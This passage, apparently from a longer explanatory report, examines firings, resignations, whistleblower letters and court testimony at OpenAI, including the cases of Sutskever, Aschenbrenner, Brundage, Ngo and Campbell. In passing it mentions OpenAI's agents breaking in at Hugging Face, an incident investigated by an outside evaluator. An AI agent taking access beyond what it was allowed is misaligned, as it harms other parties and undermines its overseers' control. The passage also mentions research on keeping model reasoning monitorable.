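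The memo also said that Altman set executives against one another, which damaged trust and productivity, according to Click2Houston (2026). Helen Toner, who was on the board at the time, testified that the board's decision to fire Altman began with Sutskever confiding some of his concerns. She said the directors acted on a pattern in Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight rather than on a single cause. In the reported testimony, Sutskever's concerns came from watching how Altman treated colleagues. This is a more ordinary explanation than the one that spread online after the firing, when people asked "What did Ilya see?" and speculated that he had witnessed an alarming technical advance.

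Sutskever's farewell in May 2024 is weak evidence of what he thought of Altman. The exit contract may have forced him to hide his real opinion, and he had a lot to lose, since he valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion when he testified. But he posted the farewell on the day OpenAI announced his departure, and it is unclear whether he had signed any exit papers by then. His opinion may also have changed, as he had publicly regretted his part in the firing and voted to bring Altman back. Or he might simply have been polite as a co-founder leaving after eight years, or might have distrusted Altman but still had confidence in the researchers.

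His testimony is better evidence than the farewell, although he now runs a competing AI company. He testified under oath about a memo he had written before he left OpenAI, when he had no rival company to promote. His large stake in OpenAI also gave him a financial reason to protect it. But he had compiled the memo to make a case against Altman, so it is unlikely to be balanced.

Altman testified the next day. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person" and said he had not been trying to deceive the board. He attributed some of the trouble to misunderstandings and said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. The verdict did not settle the dispute about his honesty.

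### The firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI accused Leopold Aschenbrenner of leaking information when it fired him in April 2024. He says the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. According to him, it contained nothing confidential, and such sharing was normal at OpenAI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks the real reason OpenAI fired him was a memo he wrote, which said the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies, including China's. He shared it with the board after a security incident. He says this caused friction between the board and the leadership and earned him a warning from HR, and that when OpenAI fired him, it explicitly told him the memo was a major reason. OpenAI denies any connection between the memo and the firing.

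The two versions overlap more than they seem to. Both sides agree that he sent a document outside the company, and an employer can have a valid ground for dismissal and also be glad to use it. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other staff who shared similar documents. If it did not punish them, his explanation would be much more likely. Saunders's testimony about weak access controls supports the memo's concern about security, since it shows that two members of the same team were worried about it, but it is not evidence of why OpenAI fired the memo's author.

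### The three researchers fired in 2026

A similar dispute broke out in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and insisted that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

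*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that each of the fired employees had a different story. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose details.

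In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for danger signs. According to the letter, he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors within the company, preserve its ability to monitor models, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

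As with Aschenbrenner, OpenAI accused safety researchers of mishandling information, and the researchers replied that they had followed the norms of the time. Outsiders cannot judge either case without the documents. But the letter contains evidence in OpenAI's favour. The researchers wrote that until the week of the firings they had been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that 394 employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. They also published their criticism about a week after losing their jobs, which the exit terms of early 2024 would have made very expensive.

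### What the leavers did with their freedom to speak

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew the exit terms, 13 AI company insiders, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Newsio, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees, four of them anonymous, and two were current or former Google DeepMind employees.

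The signatories argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their systems than they have to tell anyone. Until governments oversee these companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws do not help much because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks in question were not yet regulated. The letter, which Saunders attached to his Senate testimony, asked companies to commit to four principles:

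1. No agreement may forbid criticism over risks, and the company will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. Current and former employees will have a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support open criticism and let people raise risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
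4. The company will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding, and the signatories limited it. They accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to go to the public. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. A hotline run by the company meets only part of the second principle, which also includes a route to regulators and independent experts.

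Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), though sympathetic to the group, complained that people who sign such letters rarely connect their fears to particular products or decisions, and say little about what safe development would look like. The only specific complaint it found from Kokotajlo in the New York Times's coverage concerned Bing, Microsoft's search engine. He said some staff thought Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into it before testing the model properly, which Microsoft denied.

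The signatories said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. This is plausible, since Kokotajlo was still bound by the terms he had signed on joining, and OpenAI had withdrawn only the ban on criticism. But a whistleblower with nothing more to tell could give the same explanation. Later events supported the group somewhat. According to Senator Warren's office, Microsoft reversed its denial. The office's letter describes a 2022 test of the unreleased GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Kokotajlo had been right about the one incident he named, though the conduct was as much Microsoft's as OpenAI's. Saunders then gave the Senate his account of the security weaknesses.

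In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the company's exit contracts. They alleged "systemic violations" of federal law, whereas the open letter had mostly concerned risks that no law covered. They said OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required the company's consent before anyone gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff waive the payments Congress had created to reward whistleblowers. They wanted the SEC to act even if OpenAI was already reforming, to deter other AI companies from doing the same. Later that month OpenAI told senators that its employee handbook allowed reports to any government agency and prohibited retaliation. Warren's office asked whether the handbook or the contract would prevail if they conflicted.

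By 2025 the former employees had turned their attention to who should control OpenAI. The company planned a restructuring that would free its business from the nonprofit's control, and it had to finish by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round. On 11 April the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed a brief in the Musk case in which twelve of the former employees accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to it. The judge refused the brief.

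Twelve days later, nine former employees and more than 20 other people signed an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval OpenAI needed. Kokotajlo and Gretchen Krueger signed both the brief and the letter, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. The signatories wanted the officials to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in charge. They argued that the plan would also strip the attorneys general of their power to protect the public's interest in OpenAI.

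OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would become stronger and that the business would be a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work". The group pointed out that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed the letter worked at Anthropic. The comparison also did not address their main objection. The signatories wanted a nonprofit that could overrule OpenAI's executives, and a richer one could pay for more good causes without having that power.

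## Readiness for AGI and the decision to work outside the company

Miles Brundage left OpenAI on good terms in October 2024. He thanked his managers, accused nobody of dishonesty and wrote that he was excited to see the company "continue to ramp up investment in safety culture and processes". But he also thought that no AI company was ready for AGI, and that the rest of the world wasn't either.

### What Brundage meant by "ready"

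Brundage thought "AGI" was an overloaded term that made people picture a single threshold. His team had been developing a framework of levels of AI instead. He used "readiness" to mean being able to "safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". By this definition, a company could be ready for this year's models but not for next year's.

He asked whether OpenAI could responsibly handle increasingly powerful AI, and whether the world could manage it, including by regulating OpenAI and its competitors. He answered no to both questions and said the same of every other frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models). He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial.

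In his post, he discussed the world more than OpenAI. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within a few years at most. He wrote that the US agency responsible for tracking exported AI chips was severely short of staff and money. He also thought AI might soon create enough wealth for people to retire early in comfort, and that politics and culture were unprepared for this.

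Brundage argued that no company could solve the safety problem alone. A company cannot easily prove that its models are safe without revealing valuable secrets, so its rivals may assume that it is cutting corners and do the same. If he was right, even an OpenAI run entirely by cautious people would face pressure to hurry.

### Ready now and on track to be ready

Brundage distinguished between being ready for AGI in October 2024 and being on track to be ready in time. He did not say whether OpenAI or the world was on track, writing that this depended on how safety and security culture developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, how fast AI improved and how hard safety turned out to be. He described recent additions to OpenAI's board as steps in the right direction.

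NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns* quoted Brundage's verdict without this distinction. Obsolete's *End of an Era* included it and described his exit as a sign that the old OpenAI was dead.

Someone who expects AGI in 20 years can agree that nobody is ready for it without being alarmed, because the lack of readiness is worrying only if AGI is close or preparation is going badly. Brundage hinted at his own view when he wrote that the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career. That sounds pessimistic, but people also choose to work on problems they expect to solve.

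### Why he left and told others to join

Brundage gave three reasons for leaving and said he could not easily rank them:

- **Time and publishing limits.** He had no time for research he thought important, and OpenAI was now so prominent that it reviewed his work from many angles. He considered some limits reasonable and had helped to write the company's publication rules, but for him they had "become too much".
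- **Independence.** He found it hard to be impartial about people he worked with every day, and thought outsiders were right to question policy ideas from a company with money at stake.
- **Work largely done.** He had already told executives and the board what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He expected to do more for the world's readiness from outside.

Fortune (2024) connected the first reason to Altman's earlier anger at Helen Toner, then a board member, over a safety paper she co-wrote that implicitly criticised OpenAI. The comparison is loose, because Toner helped oversee Altman, whereas Brundage was an employee describing a review process he partly defended. The third reason is harder to assess, because he did not list the gaps he had reported or say how the board responded.

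OpenAI said it fully supported Brundage's decision. According to Brundage, it offered funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones for his planned nonprofit work, and would have no right to review what he published. He had not decided whether to accept, since the help might compromise his independence or appear to.

He said that in many or most cases people should work at OpenAI. He reasoned that regulation determined few of the important decisions at AI companies, so the people inside made them, and that every role affected the culture. He especially recommended safety and security jobs. He thought policy research was more often better done elsewhere, though OpenAI still needed some people arguing for good policies internally. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reports that he also urged his colleagues to speak their minds and raise concerns within the company.

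### Where the staff and projects went

OpenAI split up the AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. The team's economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, had recently moved out of it and were to report to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The others went to various teams. Brundage worked with Josh Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was building to promote OpenAI's mission.

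Altman announced the mission alignment team on 25 September 2024, and it lasted less than a year and a half. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed that the company had reassigned the team's seven employees and made Achiam "chief futurist". The news came out in February 2026 (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*). According to Data Phoenix, an OpenAI spokesperson called the change a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company and said the staff were doing similar work in their new roles. The company did not disclose those roles.

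Achiam's new job did not last long either. In July 2026 he told staff that he was leaving OpenAI after nearly nine years, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a Wired report. He reportedly said that no single incident had prompted him to leave and that he would keep working on safe AI outside the major labs.

The AGI Readiness projects that went to Achiam have now lost two teams and two leaders, and OpenAI has not said who is responsible for them. OpenAI's explanation could still be true, because researchers can continue a project under a new manager. In February 2026, the company strengthened a related area by hiring Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness. The preparedness team tracks and tests for catastrophic risks from OpenAI's own models, so its work covers part of Brundage's first question and little of his second.

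### Ngo's doubts about his own work

Richard Ngo resigned three weeks after Brundage and gave no single main reason. Unanswered questions about the previous year had made it harder for him to trust that his work at OpenAI "would benefit the world long-term". He had also "gradually realised" how much harder it was to contribute to the part of the mission about making AGI go well, Transformer reported. He wrote that the part about making AGI seemed "well on track", according to Data Center Dynamics.

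Ngo doubted whether good work inside OpenAI would lead to good results, given who would decide how to use it. He did not say that managers had refused him resources or skipped a safety test. He said he had enjoyed his time there, and he asked his colleagues to be clear about "when and how decisions actually serve the mission".

In a later online discussion, people disagreed about whether Ngo and Brundage had left over safety policies. A former OpenAI employee, possibly Ngo, replied that the leadership's untrustworthiness had been a significant factor in leaving, but bad safety policies had not. The commenter thought it was very hard to know which safety policies a lab should adopt, and that many of the policies safety advocates pushed for, other than better security, were mostly for show. The commenter added that someone leaving over security should first have checked what protections OpenAI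 had and objected to specific failings internally.

Distinguishing distrust of the leadership from disagreement with rules helps in reading all the parting statements. An employee can distrust the leadership without having better rules to propose, or trust it completely and still think a particular rule is bad.

### Campbell's farewell

In a message to colleagues in late November 2024, Rosie Campbell wrote the most directly about what the end of AGI Readiness meant for its staff. She was glad that OpenAI had supported a "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research", including her work on digital sentience, but with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she saw no place to continue it there.

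She told her colleagues that the mission was "not simply to 'build AGI'" and advised them to take seriously the possibility that OpenAI's current approach to safety would not be enough for the much more powerful systems the company expected within the decade. Like Brundage, she worried that the systems' capabilities would eventually exceed what the company could handle, but she did not say that its approach was failing with current models.

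### Campbell's testimony

Campbell repeated some of these concerns under oath on 7 May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyers called her in his suit against OpenAI. She said that when she joined, the company was "very research-focused" and people often talked about AGI and safety. It became more focused on products over time, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

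Her main example was a test of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran in India before OpenAI's safety board had reviewed it. She did not think the model was very dangerous, but she objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". A company that follows its review process with fairly harmless models is more likely to follow it when a mistake would be serious. The argument is sensible, but one skipped review, for a release Microsoft carried out, is weak evidence of a long shift from research to products. Her several years of experience at the company are better evidence.

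Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that building AGI probably required a great deal of money. She also agreed that commercial products needed large amounts of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". These answers are consistent if the mission is wider than building AGI, as she had told her colleagues in 2024. But they leave open how OpenAI could influence AGI if a richer company built it first.

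She also conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI had a better approach to safety than Musk's company, xAI. This was awkward for Musk, because she was his witness and he was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its principles. It barely weakened her main point, since OpenAI could be safer than xAI and still have fallen below its own earlier standard.

Press accounts of the day contain several errors or confusions about dates, including one in *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, which also covers the other witnesses.

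| Account | What it reports | What other evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| TechCrunch | Campbell joined the AGI Readiness team in 2021 | She joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to work on safety policies for outside developers' use of its models, and moved to policy research later |
| *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* | Both long-term safety teams existed when she started | OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023 |
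| The Mendocino Voice | At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI would dissolve both teams | OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, and Brundage announced the end of AGI Readiness in October |

The reporters, rather than Campbell, may have made these mistakes. The mistakes do not undermine her account of how the company changed, but they might lead readers to think that OpenAI closed both teams in one decision.

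*Sam Altman had a bad day in court* also seems to merge two incidents. It says former director Tasha McCauley testified that Altman wrongly said the legal department had excused GPT-4 Turbo from safety review before a launch in India. But the Indian test that Campbell described involved the original GPT-4, an earlier model, and the legal claim matches a separate episode that Mira Murati described. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe him.

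### Whether to leave or stay

Brundage resigned but advised most people to join OpenAI. These positions are consistent if the right choice depends on the job. A security engineer needs access to OpenAI's systems, but someone proposing laws for the whole industry may be more credible without an OpenAI salary. The rest of the disagreement depends on three premises.

Insiders can change important decisions. Brundage's career supports this to some extent, since his teams started OpenAI's external red teaming. But this depends on leaders listening to their advisers and on specialists having a job in which to do the work. Campbell stayed for a year after the board crisis and left when that job disappeared. People who distrust the leaders, as the forum commenter did, may see little value in winning an argument, because the leaders might not do what they agreed to. Insiders may also misjudge their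 own influence, for the same reason that Brundage found it hard to be impartial.

Achiam's case is informative because he stayed. In 2018 he challenged Musk in front of the whole staff over a plan to race towards AGI, and Musk called him a "jackass". Colleagues then gave him a trophy that read "Never stop being a jackass for safety", he testified, according to KTVU. He rose to lead a team with a safety-related mission and spoke for OpenAI in court. Two months later he too was leaving, to work on safe AI elsewhere. His career shows that an outspoken employee could do well at OpenAI, though his position did not prevent his team from being closed.

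**Leaving creates useful pressure from outside.** The clearest success came in May 2024, when leaked documents and Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit terms led the company to withdraw them. Resigning quietly would not have achieved this. That summer, senators wrote to Altman to ask how OpenAI was meeting its public safety commitments, and in September Saunders testified before a Senate subcommittee. But OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October. Campbell's testimony reached a jury in Musk's lawsuit, but the jury decided the case on his delay in suing.

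Brundage sought a slower kind of influence. He had come to believe that most policymakers act only when a problem seems urgent, and that they often dismiss warnings from AI companies as hype. An independent researcher can give the same warning without that handicap, but loses some inside information. By 2025 he was publicly criticising OpenAI's approach to releasing models. Campbell became managing director of Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems might have moral status, according to Foresight Institute's *Rosie Campbell*. The job let her work on one of the subjects she could no longer pursue at OpenAI, though this does not show that her work at Eleos affects what OpenAI does.

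Public exits discourage safety-minded people from taking the vacant jobs, which Obsolete suggested might explain Brundage's mild tone. Losing these applicants would matter little if OpenAI's leaders would never change course, because the applicants would have had no influence anyway. But the loss could be serious if the leaders could be persuaded, especially with AGI only a few years away. This is a guess about Brundage's motives, and he may simply have meant what he wrote about OpenAI being a good place to work.

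OpenAI continued to recruit safety staff after the exits. Scandinaro came from Anthropic, and Lilian Weng returned. But these hires do not show who turned the company down, or whether the newcomers were as willing to object as the people they replaced.
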